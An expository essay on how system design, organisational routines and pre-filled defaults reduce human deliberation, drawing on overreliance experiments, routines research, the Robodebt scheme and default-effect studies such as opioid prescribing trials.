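# How institutions and system design reduce human deliberation in technical systems

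## What deliberation is and how a system can make it unnecessary

Many people now spend part of their working day approving the output of technical systems. How much they think before approving it depends partly on their character and partly on how the work is set up, including what the software shows first, how long a check takes and who bears the consequences of a mistake. Researchers in engineering, psychology and organisational studies have examined these conditions for decades in settings such as aviation, and more recently among people who use AI.

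Deliberation means weighing reasons and alternatives for oneself before acting or approving. Suppose an insurance claims officer opens a $5,000 claim for a burst pipe. The insurer's software has already compared the claim with past ones, given it a fraud score of 12 out of 100, and placed a recommendation to pay above the photographs and the plumber's invoice. The officer can deliberate by reading the invoice, asking whether the policy covers a slow leak, and considering a partial payment before deciding. The officer can also look at the score and approve the payment without deliberating. Either way, the claimant gets the money and the file looks much the same afterwards.

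Philosophers treat deliberation as reasoning about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a person who deliberates as considering alternatives not yet carried out, assessing the considerations for and against each, and forming an intention to act. Theoretical reasoning settles what to believe. A fraud score is theoretical because it estimates how likely the claimant is to be lying. A low score is not enough to decide whether to pay, because an honest claimant may have no cover. Deliberation is also first-personal, meaning that people reason about what they themselves will do. An analyst at the insurer may have thought hard about where to set the cut-off for recommending payment, but the officer does not make that reasoning their own by pressing the button.

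### Five steps, any of which a system can take over

A decision of this kind has five steps: noticing that there is something to decide, framing the question, finding options, weighing them, and committing to one. If the software pays every claim with a score under 10 overnight, no officer notices that there is anything to decide about those claims. A fraud score at the top of the screen frames the question as whether the claimant is honest, so the officer overlooks whether the policy covers the claim. Three buttons marked pay, decline and refer leave out the option of paying half now and asking for a second invoice. A recommendation replaces the officer's own weighing of the options. If payment goes out at midnight unless somebody stops it, the software also handles the commitment, and the officer can only object.

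Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar division from the engineer's side, into four functions that designers can automate to varying degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They warn that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. Once software scores the evidence in a claim, an officer who still wants to weigh that evidence must also judge the software, which requires knowing what goes into the score.

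A person may weigh a claim, conclude that it looks wrong, and approve it anyway. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement akrasia, or weakness of will, and they disagree about whether forming an intention is part of reasoning or follows it. The gap between judging and acting matters in an office because the way work is arranged can make someone's judgement hard to act on without changing the judgement itself.

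### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists commonly divide thinking into a fast kind (System 1), which is automatic and nearly effortless, and a slow kind (System 2), which takes effort and works through a problem. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of choosing between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. The small tray offers better odds, 10% against 9%, yet people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, only slow thinking could correct this mistake. De Neys finds no solid basis for such a sharp split. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) reports that when people answer immediately and then get time to reconsider, most of those who end with the analytical answer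 had already given it the first time. A revised theory described in *The Dual Process model* (2025) also allows that slow thinking may only justify what intuition has already picked.

Speed is therefore a poor guide to quality. An officer with twenty years' experience may spot a doctored invoice at a glance, while a colleague spends ten minutes finding reasons to agree with the score. For work with technical systems, the difficulty of switching from fast to slow thinking matters more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude from earlier research that fast thinking dominates when decisions are routine, and that people do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. For example, an officer who has glanced through forty ordinary claims is likely to give the next one only a glance too.

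### Structural conditions and personal failings

A structural condition is a feature of an organisation or system that changes how much anyone in a given position deliberates, whatever their character. The officer who glances is sometimes just careless. A rough test for a structural cause is to imagine replacing the officer with someone careful. If the successor would be pressing the button just as quickly within a month, the cause is probably the job.

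Official advice tends to treat the problem as personal. Mitchell and colleagues observe that guidelines and on-screen messages urge users to audit, review and double-check what AI systems produce, while the systems give them almost no effective way to do so. Their position paper draws on other people's experiments and concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task themselves. But the complaint applies equally to the claims office, where a memo asking staff to take more care would not change the screen, the queue or the button.

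### When checking is worth the cost

A simple inequality shows how the same officer could sensibly check in one office and sensibly not check in another. It is only an illustration, since hardly anyone at a desk does the sum. A person who calculated would check an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss the person would bear if the error went through, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the expected loss that checking would prevent.

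Suppose the officer believes that 2% of recommendations are wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, a wrong payment costs $5,000, and a check takes $20 worth of time. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50, so it is worth doing. If the insurer buys better software and the officer's estimate of the error rate falls to 0.2%, a check saves only $5 on average, for a net loss of $15. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 0.8%, so an officer who is as diligent as before now has reason to stop.

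Changes in the other terms can also lead the officer to stop checking. If p is 2% again but the officer bears only $500 of a wrong payment, for example through a smaller bonus, and the insurer absorbs the rest, the product is again $5. The calculating officer stops checking, although each $20 check would still prevent $50 of loss for the insurer. A file that lacks the invoice lowers d, and a long queue raises c.

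People respond to these quantities, at least in experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They measured over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong answer. Drawing the AI's proposed path on the maze reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, compared with showing the answer alone, but made no observable difference in easy and medium ones. Writing the path out as a string of lefts and rights did not help either, which fits the idea that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. When the display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus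 for a correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 also reduced over-reliance. In medium mazes, the results were related to how much people said they enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers suggest that in hard mazes most people rely on the AI anyway.

Solving mazes for small bonuses is very different from insurance work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. The extra effort corresponds roughly to a higher c, and the favourable view to a lower p.

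The inequality treats a check as something one either does or skips. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead models a checker who chooses how long to look. Looking longer makes finding an existing error more likely, but each extra minute helps less, so the checker should stop when another minute would save less than a minute of trouble later. In the paper's worked example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair, and 600 to clear up if missed. When fewer than about 0.85% of outputs contain errors, checking takes more time than it saves. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, to about 4 minutes when 2% of outputs are wrong and 12 minutes when 10% are. The longer check exactly offsets the larger number of mistakes, so about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. Improving the system therefore saves checking time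 but does not reduce errors in the finished work until the system's own error rate falls below about 0.85%.

All of this assumes that the checker's estimate of the error rate is about right. In the same example, when errors are common, a worker who believes they are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task but adds 33.5 minutes to the total time everyone spends, including time spent dealing with missed errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of a false belief on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer looked up figures in all 40 briefs and missed no errors. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was a single AI model with the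 costs of checking written into its instructions, so the result is not direct evidence about people.

The inequality also leaves open where p comes from. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) lets simulated users solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it, and they learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. An officer who stopped checking when p was 0.002 will therefore keep believing that figure even if the software gets worse. Justifying the belief in the first place also requires a lot of evidence. By Lijo's rule of thumb, the number of error-free audits needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a threshold is about three divided by that threshold. For the officer's 0.8% threshold, that is about 375 files, each examined closely enough to catch any error. The officer's ordinary check isn't thorough enough for this, since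 it catches only half of errors.

More basically, the inequality leaves out framing and anchoring, which influence people without any such calculation. Anchoring is being pulled towards a value or answer seen before forming one's own, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it first. An officer who has read "12 out of 100" may look at the photographs sincerely and at length and still find them unremarkable. A higher penalty or an easier check may not change that. Framing can mislead even an officer who checks thoroughly. If they take the question to be whether the claimant is honest, they can verify every line of the invoice, conclude that the claimant is telling the truth, and pay for a leak that the policy excludes. The inequality also does not apply to the claims that the software paid overnight, because nobody was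 there to weigh the effort of checking them.

### The case for less deliberation

Much of the thinking that systems take away is no loss. Officers who work out deductibles by hand sometimes transpose digits, and two officers may pay different sums for identical burst pipes, which gives the claimant who gets less a fair complaint. A family with a flooded kitchen would rather have the money this week than wait for an officer to deliberate. *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language* (2019) notes that deliberate reasoning takes effort and that intuition is often sufficient. Bengio and colleagues point out that handing a mental task to a machine can also free effort for other work, though people may lose some skill.

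Some systems also judge better than the people who would second-guess them. In the research that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, a person working with an AI generally does better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone, and where the gap is wide, removing the person would give the best results. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes users who hesitate to follow predictions substantially more accurate than human ones, and argues that such under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance. According to research cited in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people in factory inspection and similar work often make an automated system's results worse when they try to improve them.

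The argument is weaker when the person and the system are about equally good. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that, in this situation, people did worse on the cases the AI got wrong than they would have done without it. An average can hide those cases, which are the ones an insurer keeps a claims officer to handle.

A fall in checking is thus not a fault in itself. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* argues that nobody can call a person over-reliant without first establishing how much checking would have been best. Complacency likewise means checking a system less often than its failures warrant, so the officer who stops at p = 0.002 is not complacent, provided the figure is right. Lijo found one case where review was plainly not worthwhile. An AI reviewer went through every line of 20 drafts by a cheaper model and corrected nothing,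 and the two together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as a stronger model working alone. Review would have been worthwhile only if the cheaper model's error rate were above 4.5%. That could be ruled out only because the model had by then produced 140 briefs without an error, which put its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence.

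## Organisational routines and rules built into software

An organisational routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of action that several people carry out together. For example, a claims officer in their second year can handle a burst pipe without working out what to do from scratch. They recognise the kind of claim, check the policy dates, read the invoice and approve payment. A colleague in accounts then releases the money without asking why. The classic theories of routines start from the great deal of thought they save.

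### How a routine takes the place of a choice

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people have limited time and attention, and that simple rules develop to save both. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, trace the idea from there to *Organizations* (1958), which Simon wrote with James March. Koumakhov and Daoud, in *Routine and reflexivity*, divide March and Simon's account into two stages. A person first classifies the situation, for example as "burst pipe, policy in force, invoice attached". The class then calls up a programme, which the person has learned as the right response to such situations. In its simplest form a programme is a rule: if A occurs, do B. The person has to look for possible responses and compare them, which March and Simon called problem-solving, only if no class fits.

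Officers do most of their remaining thinking when they sort problems into categories. An officer who files a slow leak as a burst pipe will have little reason to notice the mistake, because every later step will go normally.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter added an explanation of why routines last. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes routines as an organisation's memory, since a firm retains what it knows by continuing to do it. It also describes them as truces between people with different interests. Suppose the insurer's finance department wants officers to check every invoice, the customer service department wants payment within two days, and the two settle on checking invoices above $2,000. An officer who asks whether $2,000 is a sensible figure reopens the dispute between the departments, which is much more trouble than spending a few minutes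 thinking about the rule.

### Testing routines with a card game

Routines are hard to study in offices because researchers can't repeat the same week's work with different files. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, therefore had pairs of people develop a routine in a laboratory. They suspected that each person keeps their part of a routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle. Procedural memory works quickly and takes little attention, but people find it hard to put what it holds into words. Declarative memory, by contrast, holds facts and events.

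The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of one red suit and one black suit. Each of the two players holds one card. Of the other four, one lies face up in a target area, one lies face up below it, and two lie face down. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the board or passes. The hand ends when the red two reaches the target. The Colorkeeper may swap with the target card only if the new card has the same colour, and the Numberkeeper only if it has the same number. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs. Each pair played 40 hands and shared a payment that was larger the faster they finished.

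If the black four is in the target, the partners can replace it with the red two in two ways. The Colorkeeper can put in the black two and the Numberkeeper can follow with the red two, or the Numberkeeper can put in the red four and the Colorkeeper can follow with the red two. The quicker route depends on where the cards are, but both partners have to follow the same one.

Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs developed interlocking sequences of moves with the main characteristics of organisational routines. *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (Cohen, 2012) reports that the players acted fast, forgot slowly, and sometimes launched into a sequence that did not suit the cards. Experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for the move they expected from their partner. Procedural memory has the same properties, and this match is the main evidence for the theory. Cohen also gives a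 military example of a routine used in the wrong situation. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet soldiers landed at Havana in civilian clothes to avoid detection, then formed ranks on the dock and marched away.

In Egidi's replication, there were too many possible sequences for anyone to memorise, so players learned a few personal if-then rules for reacting to the cards or to their partner. The two sets of rules together produced the joint routine, and neither player knew everything a supervisor would need to play the best strategy. In an office of twenty people, a worker may likewise reconsider their own step without seeing the whole procedure.

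A single player can also keep using a strategy when it is no longer always the quickest. *Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2022) reports a one-person version of the card game, played by 480 visitors to a music festival in southern Italy, with €50 for the best of every 20 players. Each player was trained on one of two strategies, which was always the quickest for the first 16 hands. After that the deals were random, and the strategy was best only about half the time. Among players who reached the random deals, 19% of those trained on one strategy and 35% of those trained on the other still used their trained strategy in at least three-quarters of their remaining hands.

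Players who had not mastered the game did better if they stuck to what they knew. Skilled players who varied their strategy needed fewer moves but took longer. Only about 10% of participants counted as skilled, so many of those who varied their strategy may never have settled on one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some people get stuck than that the rest were thinking flexibly.

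In *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, Wollersheim and Heimeriks studied how people adapt when a task changes. Pairs drawn from 168 participants developed a routine, then had to swap roles without warning. The pairs that adapted better coordinated more efficiently and deliberated more over their actions. The researchers identified these pairs by how they coped with the change, so deliberation may have helped them adapt or may just be common among people who adapt well.

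### The dispute over mindlessness

In 1922, the American philosopher John Dewey distinguished intelligent habits from dead ones. A pianist's habits are intelligent in this sense if the pianist listens and adjusts while playing. Dead habits are repeated without reflection, and Dewey regarded them as a pathological extreme. Feldman and colleagues apply this view to organisations and argue that routines are rarely mindless.

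Their case rests partly on fieldwork reported in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000). Feldman spent four years and about 1,750 hours with the housing department of a large American state university, intending to study why its routines were so stable, but found that most of them were changing. At the end of each year, for example, staff inspected the students' rooms for damage, often after the students had gone, and sent the bill to the parents. The parents paid promptly. This bothered the residence hall directors, who wanted students to learn to take responsibility for their rooms. One director began listing the condition of each room with its residents in the autumn and going through the list with them before they left. By the end of the study, every director did the same.

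The department also changed how it moved 10,000 students into their halls over three days. After years of traffic jams, an administrator arranged with the police to make nearby streets one-way and gave each family thirty minutes to unload. Staff then moved the carpet sellers who were blocking the entrances. Later, the athletic department scheduled a football match for the first day, and staff had to change the dates. Feldman concludes that people adjust a routine after seeing how it turned out, so change can come from its participants as well as from a crisis or new technology.

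Geiger and Schröder (2014), in *Ever-Changing Routines?*, reply that this view gives individuals too much credit. An organisation's rule stays in force when somebody breaks it, and the organisation can punish the person who does. People also vary how they brush their teeth from day to day without changing the routine in any important way. Geiger and Schröder discuss research by Pentland and colleagues in which no two invoices were processed in the same way. This variety is weak evidence of deliberation, because two clerks can open the same windows on their screens in a different order without thinking about the order.

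Koumakhov and Daoud object that the critics have misread Simon, who seldom used the word "routine". March and Simon said that a programme need not be completely rigid, and gave the assembly line as an extreme case. They described three ways a programme leaves discretion, meaning room to decide a case on its particulars. The right action may depend on facts that come in later, the programme may itself require a search, or the person may have learned the programme through training and experience instead of from written instructions. Classifying a situation also takes thought. Koumakhov and Daoud argue that Feldman and Pentland are the ones who have trouble explaining reflection, because they treat the rule and the action as two parts of one thing and say little about how a person interprets a situation before acting.

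Koumakhov and Daoud have the better case on the textual point, since the passages they quote are hard to reconcile with mindless repetition. How much people deliberate is a separate question and seems to depend heavily on the job. Feldman chose annual routines that involved many people, and avoided batch work because she was interested in jobs with discretion. The hall directors she studied had months to think about what had gone wrong, far longer than an officer who has to clear forty claims by five o'clock.

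Who makes the changes also matters. Each hall in Feldman's study used to recruit its own student staff. Central administrators then designed a common screening process and limited how long the halls could spend on each interview, what kinds of questions they could ask and what reasons they could give for a decision. The administrators had thought hard about hiring, and their rules left interviewers with less to decide.

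### From the official to the screen to the system

Software can take this division much further. A hall director can let a nervous candidate's interview run ten minutes over the limit, perhaps without anyone minding. But if a booking system enforces the limit, the next candidate's slot still begins on time.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how decisions moved from officials to software, using the Dutch agencies that handle student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with the applicant, considers the circumstances and decides within the law. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters the facts in a form and the software works out the result. The official still judges what to enter, but the form has no box for circumstances its designers did not foresee, and some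 answers may already be filled in. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software collects the data, applies the rule and issues the decision. The remaining staff design and maintain the system, manage the process, or deal with questions and complaints.

In March and Simon's terms, the screen takes over the programme, and the system also takes over the sorting. Suppose the law gives a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. An official can ask about a student who spends half the week at each address, but a designer has to settle all such cases in advance, perhaps with a rule that checks whether the student and the parents have different registered addresses. Discretion then passes to the designer, who exercises it once for all students without meeting them.

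This has advantages, since two students with the same details get the same grant, and no official can favour a friend or penalise someone for their accent. Bovens and Zouridis acknowledged those gains, and their main concern was how to supervise the designers and protect people whom the rule fits badly. They were writing about agencies that make very large numbers of decisions under fairly formal rules. Teachers and police officers are much harder to replace with software because they spend much of their day responding to people in front of them.

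### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly such a system can go wrong. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover suspected welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, and began with a pilot in 2015. The department compared the earnings people had reported to it with the annual totals held by the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a possible debt.

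The difficulty was that the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the tax office's figure covered a year. The department bridged the gap by income averaging, which spreads a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights. A simplified example, with invented rates, shows the effect. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. For fortnightly income y between $100 and $1,100, the benefit is

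500 − 0.5 × (y − 100)

A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She correctly reports no income and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits, $6,500 in all. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, including those when she had no job. At that income, her benefit would have been only $50 a fortnight, or $650 for the 13 fortnights she claimed, so the calculation produces a debt of $5,850 even though she owes nothing.

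Averaging gives the right answer for someone who claims all year on steady pay. It also works if their pay varies but stays between $100 and $1,100, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. It can give the wrong answer for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

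Compliance officers previously investigated mismatches by hand, reviewing about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's account reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). An officer could ask the person for payslips and, if none came, ask the employer. The automated version instead sent people a letter telling them to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not reply, or could not prove their earnings from several years before, the software used the average. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 reviews a week. It had saved the cost of checking by passing the work to recipients, who were often less able to get the documents than an officer with legal powers.

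Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's case, and the software kept applying the same formula to everyone else. In 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

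The Royal Commission, under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The department's use of averaging was inaccurate and broke the rules for calculating income in social security law. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes Holmes's remark on how little interest anyone seemed to have taken in whether the scheme was legal, and how hastily the department introduced it. Removing the officers was therefore only part of the failure, because the designers and senior officials who now held the discretion had not deliberated properly either.

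Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aim to reconnect the people who see individual cases with the people who set the rules. The commission called for genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, for managers to respond to what those staff report, and for senior officials to be told about tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions. It also recommended that agencies using automated decisions explain them in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

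### Many hands

Before automation, a government that wanted to issue hundreds of thousands of doubtful debt notices would have needed many officers to prepare them, and some might have refused. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its AI model, Claude, to think and behave. People trying to seize power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work could remove this check, so Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" such attempts have required and to refuse to help, as a person might.

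Replacing many workers with one program could make a task less likely to be stopped by a refusal. If a task needs 500 people and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If a single program with the same 1% chance of refusing replaces them all, the chance of a refusal falls to 1%. Running many copies of one AI model would not restore the original odds, because the copies are likely to respond similarly to the same request.

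But on the same figures, only five of 500 people would refuse on average, and most organisations can find someone else to do five people's work. People also don't decide independently, because they watch what their colleagues do. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, ordered his men to shoot Jewish women, children and old people in the town of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward. More dropped out after the shooting began, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

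Human involvement may not be enough to prevent such errors. Britain's Post Office had plenty of staff when it prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its Horizon software had wrongly reported. In Australia, compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to warn that the Robodebt scheme was raising false debts, but it continued for nearly three more years. Officers had also sometimes used income averaging in the manual system that preceded Robodebt.

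History therefore gives little reason to think that a large staff will usually stop a wrongful order. But the old procedure for checking debts could protect people without anyone refusing an order, because officers asked employers for payslips as a routine part of the job. In the example above, those payslips would have reduced the debt from $5,850 to zero.

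## Defaults and pre-filled choices

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Under Robodebt, the default was a recipient's averaged income, which the software used if the recipient did not reply. Professionals work with defaults too. A doctor who orders a painkiller in an electronic health record may find "30 tablets" already in the quantity box. The doctor can change it to 12 in a second or two without anyone's permission, yet the pre-filled number affects how many tablets patients take home.

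### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) describes three ways a default affects a choice. The first is effort. If a prescription form is pre-filled with 30 tablets, the doctor can keep that number without typing, and may only ask whether 30 is acceptable instead of comparing it with 10, 15 and 20. The second is implied endorsement, since a doctor who is new to the hospital may suppose that someone in the pharmacy chose 30 for a good reason. The third is endowment, in which the default becomes the reference point for judging other options. If the box started empty, 12 tablets would just be a three-day supply. With 30 already on the screen, prescribing 12 feels like taking 18 tablets away from someone in pain, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

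To compare the channels, two trained coders rated how strongly each was likely to operate in 58 sets of results. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment seemed strong, but the effects did not vary with the ratings for effort. Effort may still matter, because few of the experiments varied it much. Governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chileans could opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, until the government began to require a notarised statement.

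A person can accept a default without deliberating or after considering it. For example, a prescription form may pre-fill the quantity as 30 tablets. One doctor clicks past the box without reading it, while another thinks about the patient's broken wrist and decides that 30 is reasonable. Both records show 30 tablets, so a reader can't tell from them which doctor considered the quantity.

Changing the default helps to tell the two doctors apart. If the second doctor chose 30 because of the wrist injury, a new default of 12 should make little difference, since the injury is just as painful. The test isn't perfect. A doctor who treats the default as expert advice will also move towards 12, and may have thought carefully about whether to trust it. Another clue is whether quantities vary with the injury, because doctors who weigh each patient's needs should prescribe different quantities for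 a sprained ankle and a crushed hand.

Defaults can also work on people who are paying attention. A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it promotes, but not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or whether they are told about the nudge.

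### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined results from 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, where d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, the researchers calculated d from the share of people who chose the option under each default, using a transformation usually written as

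d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀

Here p₁ is the share when people have to opt out and p₀ is the share when they have to opt in. A d of about 0.68 can mean an increase of 34 percentage points (from 33% to 67%) or 24 (from 5% to 29%), depending on p₀. Across the yes-or-no results, the average difference was 27 points.

This figure covers only comparisons between opposite defaults, not comparisons with having no default. In an online experiment on organ donation, 82% of participants agreed to donate when they had to opt out, 42% when they had to opt in, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The opt-out default thus raised agreement by only 3 points over asking people to choose, so nearly all of the 40-point gap came from the default of not donating.

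The results also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance differences in who took part accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

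Researchers have since argued about whether such averages are inflated because journals prefer positive results. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges in 2022 and reported an average d of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data and put the average at 0.04. *How well do nudges work* gives defaults as an example of nudges that change the structure of a choice. The reanalysis was less clear for this group, with a corrected estimate of 0.12 and a plausible range from zero to 0.43.

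Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argued that the Mertens average and the corrected ones are meaningless because they combine unlike things. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that a near-zero average can conceal many real effects in both directions, and that the corrections assume a symmetrical spread of effects. Its estimate for the positive results alone is 0.37, but selecting only positive results guarantees a positive average. If true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.4.

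Trials run by governments avoid much of the publication bias in academic journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test such changes for public agencies. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 269 meta-analyses, which also included incentives and other ways of changing behaviour. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063.

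Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own collection for missing studies and found that, if anything, it lacked studies with larger effects, though they advise caution because the results varied so much. A new default will probably have a smaller effect than a d of 0.68. But the later corrections mostly concern other kinds of nudge, such as providing information, and are consistent with defaults having a substantial effect.

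### Two seconds to decide

Some of the variation in default effects may come from how long people have to decide. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, gave people a 10-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. The software had already selected either "donate" or "don't donate". In the largest experiment, with 637 Americans, some participants had two seconds to answer and the rest had unlimited time. With unlimited time, the default made no significant difference: 66% donated under one default and 64% under the other. With two seconds, the gap was 46 percentage points among people who knew about the limit and 65 among those who did not.

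When White and colleagues pooled all their experiments, 78% of people with little time to decide donated if donating was the default, compared with 33% if it was not. With more time, the figures were 61% and 51%, so the default still had a small effect.

Two seconds may be too short to read a question and move a mouse, in which case participants kept the default because they had no time to decide. Earlier experiments that gave people more time found no similar effect. The default influenced people choosing light bulbs equally whether they took about 20 seconds or a minute, and in another experiment a demanding mental task did not make people more likely to keep the default. Time pressure may therefore matter mainly when it leaves almost no time to choose. White and colleagues also used very small sums, and a participant with 10 cents at stake has little reason to think for long.

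### Opioid prescriptions

Electronic prescribing is a better test of professional judgement, because trained prescribers are treating real patients and the software records every quantity. Hospitals in the United States have lowered the default quantities for prescriptions of opioid painkillers, hoping that fewer leftover tablets will reduce misuse and addiction.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. Half the sites received a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions. The others kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank box. Prescribers could freely change the number of tablets. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, each of whom had one prescription.

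The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54% at the sites with the new default, and from 28% to 36% at the other sites, where the software did not change. After adjusting for differences between the sites, the researchers attributed 7.6 percentage points of the rise to the default, along with an average reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription. About half of the rise at the sites with the new default would therefore have happened without it, so comparing only those sites before and after the change would have roughly doubled the estimate of the default's effect.

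*Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger change among patients aged 12 to 25 who had their tonsils removed at the University of Michigan. The children's service lowered its default from 30 doses to 12, after earlier patients had reported using a median of 6.5. An email told the doctors that the order form was changing but not how. Prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose from 1.4% to 44.3%, while a comparison service that kept its old settings wrote none. The average prescription fell from 22.3 doses to 16.1. The trial was not randomised and had only 237 patients, but 27 of the 52 prescriptions written through the new form were for 12 doses, compared with none of the nine written some other way, which supports the researchers' explanation that the default caused the change.

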